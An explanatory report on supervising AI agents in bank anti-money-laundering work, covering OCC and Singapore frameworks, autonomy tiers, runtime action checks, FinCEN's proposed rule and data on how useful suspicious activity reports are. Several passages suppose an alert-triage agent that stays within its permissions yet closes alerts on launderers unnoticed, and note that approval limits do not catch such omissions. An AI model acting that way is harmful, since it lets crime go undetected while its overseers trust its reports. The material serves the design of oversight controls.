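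### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC adopted much of this approach in Bulletin 2026-54, the examiners' framework it published on 4 November 2026. The framework covers everyday uses of AI such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It focuses on generative and agentic AI because the April guidance still applies to other AI models.

Under its overarching principle, controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may rate a use of AI by those consequences, by the "transfer of agency" (how far the bank has handed the decision or action to the system) and by the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

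This differs from SR 26-2, under which the payment agent's simplicity would help keep it out of a model inventory. An examiner using the November framework might look at the agent first.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The last column of this table lists questions an examiner might ask about the alert-triage agent under each pillar.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the alert-triage agent |
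|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can it only recommend, or can it also close alerts? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if it clears a launderer? |
| Control | Model risk management; human involvement, in or on the loop; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance | What stops it from telling a customer about a report? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human involvement, in or on the loop; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who is accountable for it, and who watches its closure rate? |
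| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who reviews the alerts if the bank switches it off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Can the bank show how it reached a given recommendation? |

The first component resembles a job description. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what an agent is and is not for, who or what may start it, the data and systems it may use, the actions it could take, and the circumstances that call for human review or suspension. The bank may do this before deployment and again after any material change.

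When rating an agent's risk, the bank may also consider whether it can reverse the agent's action, how many permissions the agent has, how sensitive its data are and which other systems depend on it. The OCC gives examiners a method for sorting uses into risk tiers, but the method and the tier definitions are illustrative, so a bank can use its own.

Human involvement may vary with the consequences, the agent's autonomy and the volume of work. A person in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it. A person on the loop monitors the agent and must have the authority and practical ability to step in. As part of operational resilience, a bank may also plan for outside agents that reach it through its own channels.

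The OCC kept model risk management, and Morrison Foerster reports that some of its principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating, governing and monitoring AI agents. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to an agent's potential consequences, how fast it changes, how much its answers to the same input vary, and how heavily it relies on vendors. An agent whose errors could be serious may warrant more independent validation, for example. Performance monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average results. A bank could therefore reuse much of the validation plan for its alert-triage agent and add controls on what the agent can do.

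The word "may" recurs because the framework guides examiners but binds no one. The OCC states that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that banks need not use it to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it, meaning how much AI risk they will accept.

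The higher threshold for formal findings, which took effect two days before the framework appeared, limits what an examiner can do about a badly controlled agent. An examiner could still issue a finding about an agent with excessive access to the payment system, because a large wrongful transfer would harm the bank's finances. The examiner might not be able to do so for an agent that closes laundering alerts too readily, unless its closures can be tied to a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act.

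It is unclear whether the agencies have issued the request for information on AI they promised in April. The OCC intends to update its framework regularly in response to feedback, so banks have another way to comment.

### Checks that run while the agent acts

Most of the OCC's components concern what a bank does before an agent starts work or after it has acted. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has concentrated on the time in between. On 3 July 2026 it published a white paper with banks and technology firms, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), where "runtime" means while the software is running. According to Fintech News Singapore, the paper addresses agents that act on their own, for instance by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit. Such agents can work too fast for a person to intervene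 in practice, so the bank needs safeguards that work at the same speed.

SAFR checks an agent's proposed action before it is executed. Hsu and colleagues write that the system checks the agent's identity, the authority the institution has delegated to it, and the institution's own controls and risk thresholds. A disposition engine decides what happens to the proposed action, and a tamper-evident audit log keeps the record.

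Suppose the alert-triage agent proposes to block a customer's account. The system first confirms that the request comes from that agent and that the bank has authorized it to block accounts. It then applies the bank's rules, which might forbid automatic blocks on accounts used to pay wages. Finally, it compares the case with the thresholds. If the agent may block balances of up to $50,000 and this account holds $80,000, the request goes to a person. These checks work even when the language model fails to follow its instructions, but they would still allow a mistaken block on an innocent customer with $9,000 in the account.

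A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes the SAFR paper as a shift away from static oversight of models. However, SAFR is a proposal, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and does not indicate future rules.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and telecommunications, had already released a broader framework in January 2026. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* applies to all sectors and is also non-binding. According to Claw Times, it covers limits on risk set at the start, real human accountability, technical controls, and the responsibility of end users. A bank limits an agent's risks before launch, when it chooses the agent's tasks and access. SAFR's checks would belong among the technical controls, because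 they run each time the agent tries to act.

### Placing the alert-triage agent

Hsu and colleagues offer a scale of autonomy that shows how changing an agent's permissions changes its risk. At T0 the agent only reads or suggests. At T1 a person starts each action. At T2 the agent carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a defined hazard. At T4 it acts without approval inside fixed bounds, and software blocks anything outside them. If the bank cannot specify an agent's bounds or fallback, the agent gets no tier, and the bank should fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

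They also sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard each is to undo. The classes run from reading records to creating further agents, which comes last because it multiplies what the system can do. Moving funds and filing a suspicious activity report are irreversible.

The bank's configuration determines the tier, so the same software can sit in several places on the scale:

| What the agent may do | How reversible the action is | Tier | What could catch a mistake |
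|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend closing or escalating an alert | Fully reversible | T2 | The analyst who approves each decision |
| Close low-risk alerts itself | Semi-reversible | T3 | A later review of closed cases |
| Block accounts within set limits, without approval | Partially reversible | T4 | Software limits beforehand, the customer's complaint afterwards |

The first row closely follows Hsu and colleagues' worked example. Their agent may read and analyse case data, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but it may not close a case, file a report, contact a customer or freeze an account. Its approved scope covers structuring and the rapid movement of funds, and excludes trade-based laundering, sanctions evasion and complex shell companies. The assessment expires after a month, or earlier if the model, tools, scope or controls change materially.

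The scale's wording would also allow T0 for this agent, since the agent only makes suggestions. Hsu and colleagues choose T2, presumably because it works through the whole alert before an analyst approves the result. They list the consistency of such classifications as an open question. If approval logs show that analysts accept everything by reflex, they would move the agent to T3, whatever its settings.

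Under the OCC's approach, the recommending agent would rate lower than the other two. Missing a launderer has the same consequences in each case, but the bank transfers much less agency to the recommending agent because an analyst still makes the decision.

Giving the agent the power to close alerts changes its role, even if its model and instructions stay the same. Hsu and colleagues give a very similar example of T3, a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts with written reasons and escalates unknown patterns. Such an agent decides which cases a person sees, and it may fail to recognize those it should escalate.

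An agent that blocks accounts resembles the example given for T4, a card-fraud system that declines payments within milliseconds under preset rules. The bank would have to show that software prevents any action beyond the agent's limits, and that the agent stops safely when something fails. If an analyst approved every block, the agent could stay at T2.

Judged by how easily it can be reversed, closing an alert is less serious than blocking an account, but this ranking ignores whether anyone will notice a mistake. A shopkeeper whose account is wrongly blocked will call the bank within hours because she cannot pay her suppliers, whereas a launderer will not complain that the agent closed an alert about him. The bank can reopen his case only if someone finds a reason to. A bank should probably treat the power to close alerts as at least as risky as a tightly capped power to block accounts.

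### A contained agent can still have poor judgement

The alert-triage agent could recommend closing every alert while staying within its permissions and transaction limits, with complete logs and its owner's name on file. It would still be useless, and launderers would benefit if analysts trusted it. Hsu and colleagues concede a similar point about their proposed assurance for agent platforms, which covers only containment and "says nothing about whether any particular agent's work is good".

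The objection is especially strong in financial crime because the typical failure is an omission, as when a bank misses laundering. Limits on action suit an agent that might send money to the wrong person, but they would not reveal an omission.

Supporters can reply that limits were never meant to be the only safeguard. The OCC's framework still includes testing and independent challenge. Hsu and colleagues require minimum results as well as boundaries, and in the alert-triage example a single invented fact in a drafted narrative would fail the agent, however good its average results. The bank can then match the evidence of good judgement it needs to what the agent is permitted to do, as an employer does with a recruit on probation. It might let the agent only recommend at first, on one kind of alert, and compare its advice with the analysts' decisions. If the results are good, it could let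 the agent close a narrow group of cases. Requiring proof of good judgement before any use would also hold the agent to a standard that the bank's human investigators have never met, since the bank seldom learns which of their closed cases involved launderers.

Limits on action work well for payments, blocked accounts and letters to customers, where mistakes leave traces and a cap contains the damage while the bank learns. They work less well for closing alerts. A cap of 200 closures a day limits the number of mistakes but not their size, since one closed alert could concern a network that moves millions. Restricting the agent to small accounts would help less than it seems, because launderers already split their money into small amounts to avoid attention.

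A bank that lets its agent close alerts needs evidence about the agent's judgement from the first day, such as second reviews of randomly chosen closures. The agent's owner should be required to withdraw the permission if reviewers find too many mistakes.

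## The view that supervisors should judge results, not procedures

Officials at the US Treasury argue that supervisors spend too much effort on how banks look for crime and too little on what they find. A bank could validate its alert-triage agent, restrict its permissions and log its every step, yet still send the police nothing useful. Under the officials' approach, an examiner would ask whether the agent's work leads to useful reports and would mostly leave the bank to decide how to build and check the agent.

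### Why banks put effort into paperwork

An examiner can quickly check whether a validation report exists, how old it is and whether anyone acted on its findings. Examiners find it much harder to tell whether the monitoring catches launderers, and the FFIEC's manual points them towards the process anyway.

A compliance officer who knows that examiners judge procedures will spend spare staff time on documentation. Suppose an analyst could either trace payments among a group of shell companies or write up why the cash-deposit rule starts at $7,000 and not $6,500. The bank gets no credit if he traces the payments and finds nothing, but the examiner can criticize it if the write-up is missing. In October 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", and FinCEN (2026) repeated the phrase in its proposal to rewrite the rules for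 AML programmes.

Suspicious activity reports can also become mere paperwork. According to American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, banks that saw suspicious activity continue would typically file a follow-up report every 90 days and keep the customer. For more than 20 years, these reports served as a "regulatory shield". When major money laundering cases became public, large banks pointed to the number and regularity of their reports as evidence of good controls.

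The reports also take time. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a survey in which banks said they spent an average of 21.41 hours on each one, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. At the banks' average, filing 10,000 reports a year would occupy more than 100 full-time staff. The survey came from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group whose members would save money under lighter rules. But a former criminal investigator at the Internal Revenue Service also has doubts about the reports, recalling in Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* that many rested largely on cash activity and thresholds.

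### FinCEN's proposed rule

FinCEN's proposal, published on 10 April 2026, covers eleven types of financial institution, from banks to casinos. It would treat an AML programme as effective if the institution establishes and maintains it.

Establishing a programme means designing one with four parts: policies and controls based on the institution's risks, independent testing, a compliance officer located in the United States, and staff training. Maintaining it means carrying out that design "in all material respects".

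A bank that has properly established its programme would face enforcement or a significant supervisory action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. FinCEN's examples of what could count include controls neglected for lack of staff and a monitoring system that misses material volumes or types of transactions. This protection would not cover a badly designed programme, or one the bank fails to update when its risks change significantly.

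Suppose the bank's written procedures require a second review of 1 percent of the alerts its agent closes. If staff skip the reviews for a week, the lapse is probably isolated and the bank is safe. If the bank cuts the reviewers' jobs and nobody checks a closure all year, the failure looks systemic. If the procedures never required any check, an examiner could argue that the bank had not established a proper programme, and the higher threshold would not apply.

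The proposal would also restrain examiners and auditors. FinCEN does not want them to substitute their own subjective judgement for the bank's. Auditors should use objective criteria, such as whether the bank directed its resources to the risks identified in its own risk assessment. An auditor who disliked an agent closing cash-deposit alerts could ask whether the risk assessment supported it, but could not object just because he would have decided differently. This fits poorly with effective challenge, which depends on such disagreement.

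Before an enforcement or significant supervisory action, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had given the police highly useful information, and whether its innovative work, including effective use of AI, had produced "demonstrable outputs". The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) interprets this to mean that effective use of AI would be a mitigating factor. Bank supervisors acting under FinCEN's authority would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of a significant action and consider its views.

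The OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator issued matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described them as proposals in late October, and no agency appears to have issued a final rule since. If FinCEN keeps the twelve-month delay it proposed, its rule cannot take effect before December 2027.

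Lawyers disagree about how much would change. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* (2026) finds that the proposed standards largely track existing expectations and remove no duties. The definition of "effective" supports that reading. In 2020 FinCEN asked whether to define an effective programme as one that, among other things, gives the authorities information with "a high degree of usefulness". The 2026 text defines effectiveness by a programme's parts and whether the bank carries them out, and leaves usefulness only as something for the director to consider. Under the proposal, supervisors would therefore mostly judge procedures more leniently, with little shift towards judging results.

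### Crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts offered a more precise account of how supervision can produce useless reports. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), Takáts modelled a bank that watches a money transfer and a government that decides how hard to investigate it. He assumed that:

- a short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only whether the bank filed one;
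- the government fines the bank for missing laundering that it later prosecutes, but never for a false alarm;
- the bank can never be certain whether a transfer is laundering;
- the bank has to pay both to monitor transfers and to report them;
- nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the bank knew when it made its decision.

Suppose 2 percent of transfers are laundering, and the bank looks for a warning sign that appears in 90 percent of laundering transfers and 10 percent of honest ones. The chance that a transfer with the sign is laundering is (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1), or 15.5 percent, compared with about 0.23 percent for a transfer without it. If the bank reports only transfers with the sign, the government can tell which transfers are more likely to be laundering. In the model, the government's best effort is proportional to the chance of laundering, so if it has a 1 percent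 chance of uncovering the truth about an unreported transfer, it has a 69 percent chance for a reported one.

Filing a report on a transfer without the warning sign costs the bank, say, $100. If the bank does not file, it pays the fine only if the transfer is laundering and the government finds out, which has a probability of 0.0023 × 0.01. Filing becomes cheaper once the fine exceeds about $4.4 million. The bank then reports every transfer, and the government no longer learns anything from a report.

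If monitoring costs $5 a transfer, the same assumptions give these results:

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transfer is laundering | Share of laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Does not monitor | No reports | 9% |
| About $92,000 to $4.4 million | Reports transfers with the warning sign | 15.5% | 62% |
| Above $4.4 million | Reports every transfer | 2% | 9% |

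The highest fines thus catch no more launderers than no fines at all, and the bank wastes money on monitoring and filing. Takáts proposed lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. He also found that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more, which already raises the bank's risk of paying a fine.

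The result depends heavily on the first assumption. The written account in a real suspicious activity report lets an investigator tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. Software that ranked reports well could recover much of the information that is lost in the model. Real banks also do not report everything, so any loss is more gradual than in the table.

Takáts found US figures that fit his theory. Fines rose steeply around 2000, and the yearly increase in reports from banks and other deposit-takers more than doubled, from about 20,000 in 1997–2000 to about 44,500 in 2001–2004. Federal laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. National totals cannot show that the reports caused the decline, since prosecutors may have changed their priorities, especially after the September 2001 attacks.

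Italian evidence is mixed on whether banks "cry wolf" by filing too many poor reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks filed more reports, mainly when the supervisor then took some action, and the increase included high-quality reports as well as poor ones. That is evidence against crying wolf, at least at the level of pressure Italian banks then faced. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concluded that false alarms probably rose after Italy gave banks more room for judgement in 2009.

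The theory also complicates the case for judging results. In the model, the bank files too many reports because the government punishes it for a result, missing a launderer, and ignores false alarms. A supervisor who judged banks only by the criminals they missed would make this over-reporting worse. FinCEN's proposal would limit punishment for flaws in a programme, but McDermott notes that the limit would not cover breaches of the duty to file reports. Rusch (2025), in *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports*, points out that banks have paid penalties for missing and late reports for two decades. They would therefore still have a reason to file defensively.

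AI agents could strengthen that reason. If an agent cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything drops from $4.4 million to $442,000. Thomson Reuters expects agents to cause a surge in reports and warns that they may add noise. A bank might even present the surge as one of the "demonstrable outputs" that FinCEN would credit.

### The complaint that validation holds back better tools

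In 2021 the bank supervisors and FinCEN asked the public how well model risk principles suited AML compliance. Commenters worried that supervisors would apply SR 11-7 to AML policies and controls. FinCEN, which was never a party to that guidance, now shares some of their concerns and suspects that an approach designed for other kinds of risk is "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" for illicit finance. A week after FinCEN published this view, the supervisors withdrew SR 11-7.

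Validation could slow a bank down. To replace a fixed cash-deposit rule with a machine-learning score, the bank has to document the score, compare it with the rule, answer the validators' questions and probably run both systems for a while. Launderers can change their methods in the meantime. The old rule's paperwork is already complete, so a cautious compliance officer may prefer to keep the rule even if she believes the score would catch more laundering.

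FinCEN gives no figures for such delays when it discusses the complaint, and the banks that complain would save money if it succeeded. A bank also needs some form of validation to know whether the delayed tools are better, because a new score that halves the number of alerts might be removing false alarms or missing launderers. The complaint is a good argument for faster and simpler tests, but a weaker one for leaving them out.

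### What a results standard would measure

A supervisor has to observe a bank's results to judge it by them, and even the bank can seldom observe them. The available measures are poor substitutes. A bank can show that an agent cleared a backlog in a week, but it could show the same if the agent had closed every launderer's case.

Counting reports does not work either. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Dirty Money* that US banks under more pressure to make profits report more laxly and attract criminal customers, which leads to more suspicious activity. They also found more reports in counties where banks compete harder and earn less. A high count can therefore come from diligent staff or from many criminals. The crimes that banks miss are hard to measure even with access to official records, and dalla Pellegrina and colleagues had to infer the trend in missed cases from a theoretical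 model.

Without a way to measure results, a results standard mainly changes who has discretion. FinCEN would give banks more, reasoning that they know their customers and risks better than regulators do. Gao and colleagues' findings suggest that some banks would use it to look less carefully. FinCEN's director would also gain discretion, because he or she could weigh any factor the director "deems appropriate". The agency has asked commenters whether the terms "effective" and "significant or systemic failure" are clear enough.

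Defenders of the proposal can answer that supervisors do not see missed crime now either, and that a long validation file makes this easier to forget. The present system's record is also unimpressive. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international AML standards, and two other bodies have concluded that the United States is falling short, although the article's headline does not support looser rules. FinCEN also says that it will not accept "paper programs" that formally meet the requirements but fail to detect laundering. Its proposal would keep independent testing, and examiners would still check whether a bank allocates its resources in line with its risk assessment.

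Supporters of this view have a better reply, which is that supervisors can observe some results. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports, has data on both their number and their quality. Without those data, Gara and colleagues could not have tested whether banks were filing too many uninformative reports. FinCEN could likewise tell each bank which of its reports helped an investigation. It does not currently publish enough data for outsiders to evaluate the system, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in *Cato Expert* (2026). But the Italian banks improved after inspections that led to some action against them, and FinCEN's proposal would make significant action rarer.

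Grading reports would also miss the cases that the alert-triage agent wrongly closes, since those produce no report. To judge these errors, a supervisor would have to make the bank reopen a sample of closed cases, which is a procedure.

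## How much crime anti-money-laundering monitoring detects

To judge a bank's monitoring by its results, a supervisor would need to know its precision (the share of alerts that concern real crime) and its sensitivity (the share of real crime that triggers an alert). No country appears to publish either number. Researchers instead use figures on the criminal money that authorities seize, the alerts that banks turn into reports, and the reports that help the police. The results look poor on all three measures, but some of the best-known percentages rest on little data, and most of them do not measure detection.

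### The share of criminal money that governments seize

A UN Office on Drugs and Crime report, *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), found that governments seize about 0.2 percent of the money criminals launder, a figure critics often quote. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported a higher figure for the EU in *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016). Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimated that the whole policy's effect on criminal finances is less than 0.1 percent.

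| Estimate | Money seized or recovered a year | Criminal money a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODC: world, about 2010 | $3.1 billion seized | $1.6 trillion available for laundering | 0.2% |
| Europol: EU, 2010–2014 | €2.4 billion seized or frozen, €1.2 billion finally confiscated | €110 billion in proceeds | 2.2% and 1.1% |
| Pol: world, 2020 | $3 billion recovered | $3 trillion generated | 0.1% |

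UNODC pooled earlier studies to estimate that between $1.2 trillion and $2.3 trillion of criminal money was available for laundering in 2009. For seizures it used US State Department data, which recorded $3.1 billion across 38 countries, more than 80 percent of it in North America. UNODC warned that no method of estimating the total is a "gold standard", but the share seized is small across the whole range, between 0.13 and 0.26 percent. Missing seizures are a bigger concern than the uncertain total, because the State Department data covered only 62 countries.

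The report contrasted this with drugs, where police seize more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine. It mainly blamed the gap on governments' poor use of the legal powers they already had. Part of the gap probably exists because laundered money, unlike cocaine, looks legal until someone connects it to a crime.

Europol asked national asset recovery offices how much they had seized and confiscated. Twenty-one offices supplied figures for seizures, and 15 for final confiscations. Europol dropped the highest and lowest national totals, averaged the rest, calculated the average as a share of GDP, and applied that share to the whole EU. The highest total ranged from €4.4 billion to €9.1 billion over the five years, so a single country reported more each year than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. This may be because some countries supplied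 running totals instead of yearly amounts. If the highest totals were yearly amounts, authorities seized at least 4 percent of criminal proceeds, and in one year more than 8 percent.

Europol's result depends just as much on its figure for criminal proceeds. The €110 billion came from Transcrime, an Italian research institute, and equals 0.9 percent of EU GDP, whereas UNODC put proceeds at 3.6 percent of world GDP. If proceeds were 3.6 percent of EU GDP, the same seizures would amount to about 0.5 percent of them. In 2020 the European Commission still quoted figures of 2 percent of proceeds frozen and 1 percent confiscated, according to Wahl's *Commission Assesses EU’s Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime*.

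Pol's claim that compliance costs more than a hundred times what it recovers has been widely repeated, and *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the calculation in full. The $3 billion recovered is almost what UNODC had counted a decade earlier, so his percentage is lower than UNODC's mostly because he uses a larger estimate of criminal money. His compliance cost, more than $300 billion a year, is also at the high end of estimates. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British security think tank RUSI, cites an estimate of over $200 billion for 2023. Two years before publishing his headline figure, Pol (2018), in *Uncomfortable truths?*, had described the seized share as an interim proxy for effectiveness and conceded that some of the data were "poorly substantiated".

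A seizure rate is also a weak guide to what banks detect. It counts cash that police find in the boot of a car without help from any bank. When a bank's report leads to a conviction but the defendant has already spent the money, or a bank's questions scare a launderer away, there is nothing to seize.

How much the authorities recover also depends on how quickly someone reports the crime. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program tries to freeze stolen money before fraudsters move it. In fiscal 2025 it received reports of more than $362.6 million in losses, and its partners froze $182.2 million, about half. Half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as someone such as a supplier and asks a company to pay a new account. The company notices the loss and reports it, whereas a drug dealer's deposit leaves no such victim to alert the authorities.

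### How many alerts become reports

The most detailed account of what happens to alerts is *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021). Matthew Redhead, a former head of strategic intelligence at the bank HSBC, wrote it for the research institute of Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. He drew on industry surveys and 63 interviews from 2020 with people in compliance, regulation, policing and related fields. He concluded that investigators dismiss 70 to 95 percent of alerts as false alarms and that 2 to 10 percent lead to a report. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, the share of alerts that led to reports was 14 percent in retail banking, 5 percent for corporate customers, 1 percent in wealth management and 0.2 percent in capital markets.

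These percentages measure how often investigators agree with the software, not how often it is right. An alert counts as a false alarm when the investigator finds nothing unusual or suspicious, and the investigator can be wrong. Redhead reports that banks often staff the first level of review with new graduates in offshore centres, and a former investigator compared the work to "drinking from a fire hose". If one of those graduates hurriedly clears a launderer, the bank's statistics record another false alarm, and an alert-triage agent trained on such decisions would learn to clear him too.

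Alerts from people lead to reports much more often than automated ones. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60 percent of the alerts raised by branch and other front-office staff lead to a report, probably because staff rule out the obvious innocent explanations before raising an alert. Several police officers and regulators also found these reports more useful because they contained more detail.

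Police use only a small share of reports straight away. Redhead cites a 2017 Europol survey, in which about 10 percent of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value, and a 2019 study in which former senior police officials put the figure at 1 to 2 percent. If these estimates are right, 1,000 alerts produce between 20 and 100 reports, and at most ten of those help an investigation soon. The figures are based on experienced people's impressions, since the authorities seldom trace what happens to a report. They also leave out reports that prove useful years later.

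Monitoring misses some laundering partly because a bank looks for crime in its own records, while launderers spread their money across several banks. US law lets financial institutions share information about suspected laundering, and more than 7,200 have registered to do so. But only about 65,000, or 1.4 percent, of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing, according to FinCEN.

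Redhead's interviewees thought that the rates of false alarms and reports had stayed about the same for several decades. Over much of that time, supervisors expected large US banks to validate their monitoring systems, so the lack of progress is evidence against the claim that validation makes models accurate. The evidence is weak, however, because banks often did not do the work. Singapore's supervisor found in 2018 that many institutions had no schedule for reviewing their monitoring settings. A vendor told Redhead that he regularly visited medium-sized firms that had assumed the software's default settings were all they needed.

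Redhead's paper also offers some evidence on the complaint that validation delays better tools, for which FinCEN gave no figures. Specialists in Europe and Asia told him they could test and calibrate a change to a monitoring system within a month, but approval could take two or three months. Model validation, review cycles and the number of managers who had to agree all contributed to the wait. Banks also have reason to hesitate because, if a new system finds patterns that the old one missed, they may have to search several years of past transactions for them. A compliance chief who expects to leave soon has little incentive to start that.

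### What Italian police did with the reports

Italy keeps better records than most countries of what happens to suspicious transaction reports after they are filed. *From (Possible) Detection to Action* (Nazzari and Aziani, 2025) used official data on reports from 2009 to 2021 and found that one in 16 contributed relevant information to existing criminal proceedings and one in 99 led to a new criminal investigation.

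They had explained the method in an earlier version that covered the years to 2020, *What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?* (2023). Banks, notaries, casinos and other businesses send their reports to Italy's financial intelligence unit, which adds information and passes them to the economic crime police and an anti-mafia agency. Aziani and Nazzari combined the unit's annual reports with the government's reports to parliament and an international evaluation of Italy. The economic crime police had analysed about 882,000 reports. They shelved nearly half as irrelevant, sent some to local units because they might matter for tax, and gave about 233,000 to special units for a full laundering inquiry. By the time of the study, the special units had finished with about 194,000 of them:

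| Outcome of a full inquiry | Share of outcomes |
|---|---|
| No interest to the courts | 60.1% |
| Supported an investigation already under way | 24.1% |
| Courts asked who had filed the report | 7.9% |
| New criminal proceedings | 3.9% |
| Administrative breach, such as an illegal cash payment | 3.7% |

Twenty-eight percent of the outcomes contributed to a criminal case, new or old. The headline ratios are much lower because they are shares of all the reports that police analysed, including those they shelved at once. The ratio for new cases is also uncertain, because the 2023 version gives the number of new proceedings as 7,712 in one place and 8,979 in another, which would make the ratio one report in 114 or one in 98.

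About 88 percent of the new proceedings concerned crimes other than laundering, such as fraud, loansharking and tax evasion. Detecting the crimes that generate the money is much of the purpose of monitoring, so a bank that tested its monitoring only against laundering convictions would miss most of what its reports achieve.

The study also found that 15 percent of the economic crime police's laundering investigations began with a report. In the 2023 version, this figure covers only 2010 to 2014, when the share fell from about 30 to about 9 percent, so it may no longer hold.

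Nazzari and Aziani warn that accuracy may have declined as the number of reports grew. Police found 71 percent of the 17,245 reports they analysed in 2012 relevant to an investigation, but only 19 percent of the 147,436 they analysed in 2017. The number of relevant reports still rose from about 12,200 to about 28,000, though only 12 percent of the additional 130,000 reports were relevant. The comparison may exaggerate the decline, because in 2012 police analysed only 28 percent of the reports they received and may have picked the most promising, while in 2017 they were clearing a backlog.

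Between 2009 and 2020, the number of people whom police reported to the courts for laundering roughly doubled, from 1,161 to 2,300, while the number of reports reaching the police grew sixfold. Those reports have kept increasing since, to a record 162,000 in 2025, according to Ursino's *That is why civil servants do not report possible offences*.

Evidence from other EU countries is similar. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (2025) uses public data to compare the number of reports with the number of laundering convictions across the EU. According to RUSI's summary, each additional report adds less as the total rises. If most useful reports lead to cases about other crimes, as in Italy, a study of laundering convictions will understate what the reports achieve, but that does not obviously explain why the return should fall.

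None of the Italian figures measures how many launderers the banks missed. The rate of one report in 16 roughly indicates how useful the reports are, but it does not depend on what share of the country's launderers the banks caught.

### What American investigators do with theirs

The best US data come from the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where 11.7 percent of the investigations opened in fiscal 2025 began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Nine in ten of those filings reported suspicions, so about 10.4 percent of investigations began because a bank or another business suspected something. IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* shows that 88.6 percent of investigations had at least one filing about the main subject.

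The 88.6 percent figure is weak evidence that the reports are useful. Two-thirds of the subjects had a routine cash report, which any busy restaurant owner would have. Some of the suspicious activity reports may also have followed the investigation, for instance if a bank looked harder at a customer after receiving a subpoena. The division reports a 98 percent conviction rate for prosecutions in which it had filings on the subject, but gives no rate for prosecutions without them, so the figures don't show whether the reports made a difference.

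*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), by Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, makes the critics' case from these data by comparing the number of filings with his estimate of the investigations they started. However, 21.5 million of the filings are routine cash reports, which don't indicate suspicion. The estimate of 275 fits his assumption of 2,631 investigations in the year if he counted only those that began with a suspicious activity report. Counting those that began with any filing would give about 308. Comparing the 275 investigations with only the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports is fairer, but still gives one investigation for about every 17,000 reports. The Italian ratio of one in 99 is far higher largely because it covers a whole country's criminal cases, while the IRS figure covers one division of one agency.

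Anthony's argument does not depend on the exact ratio. Parliaments and Congress made banks report their customers on the ground that crime would otherwise go unnoticed. Anthony argues that if investigators mostly look up reports on people they already suspect, they could get a warrant for the bank's records instead. A former FinCEN director told him that the FBI had found the database useful for checking a suspect's name and address.

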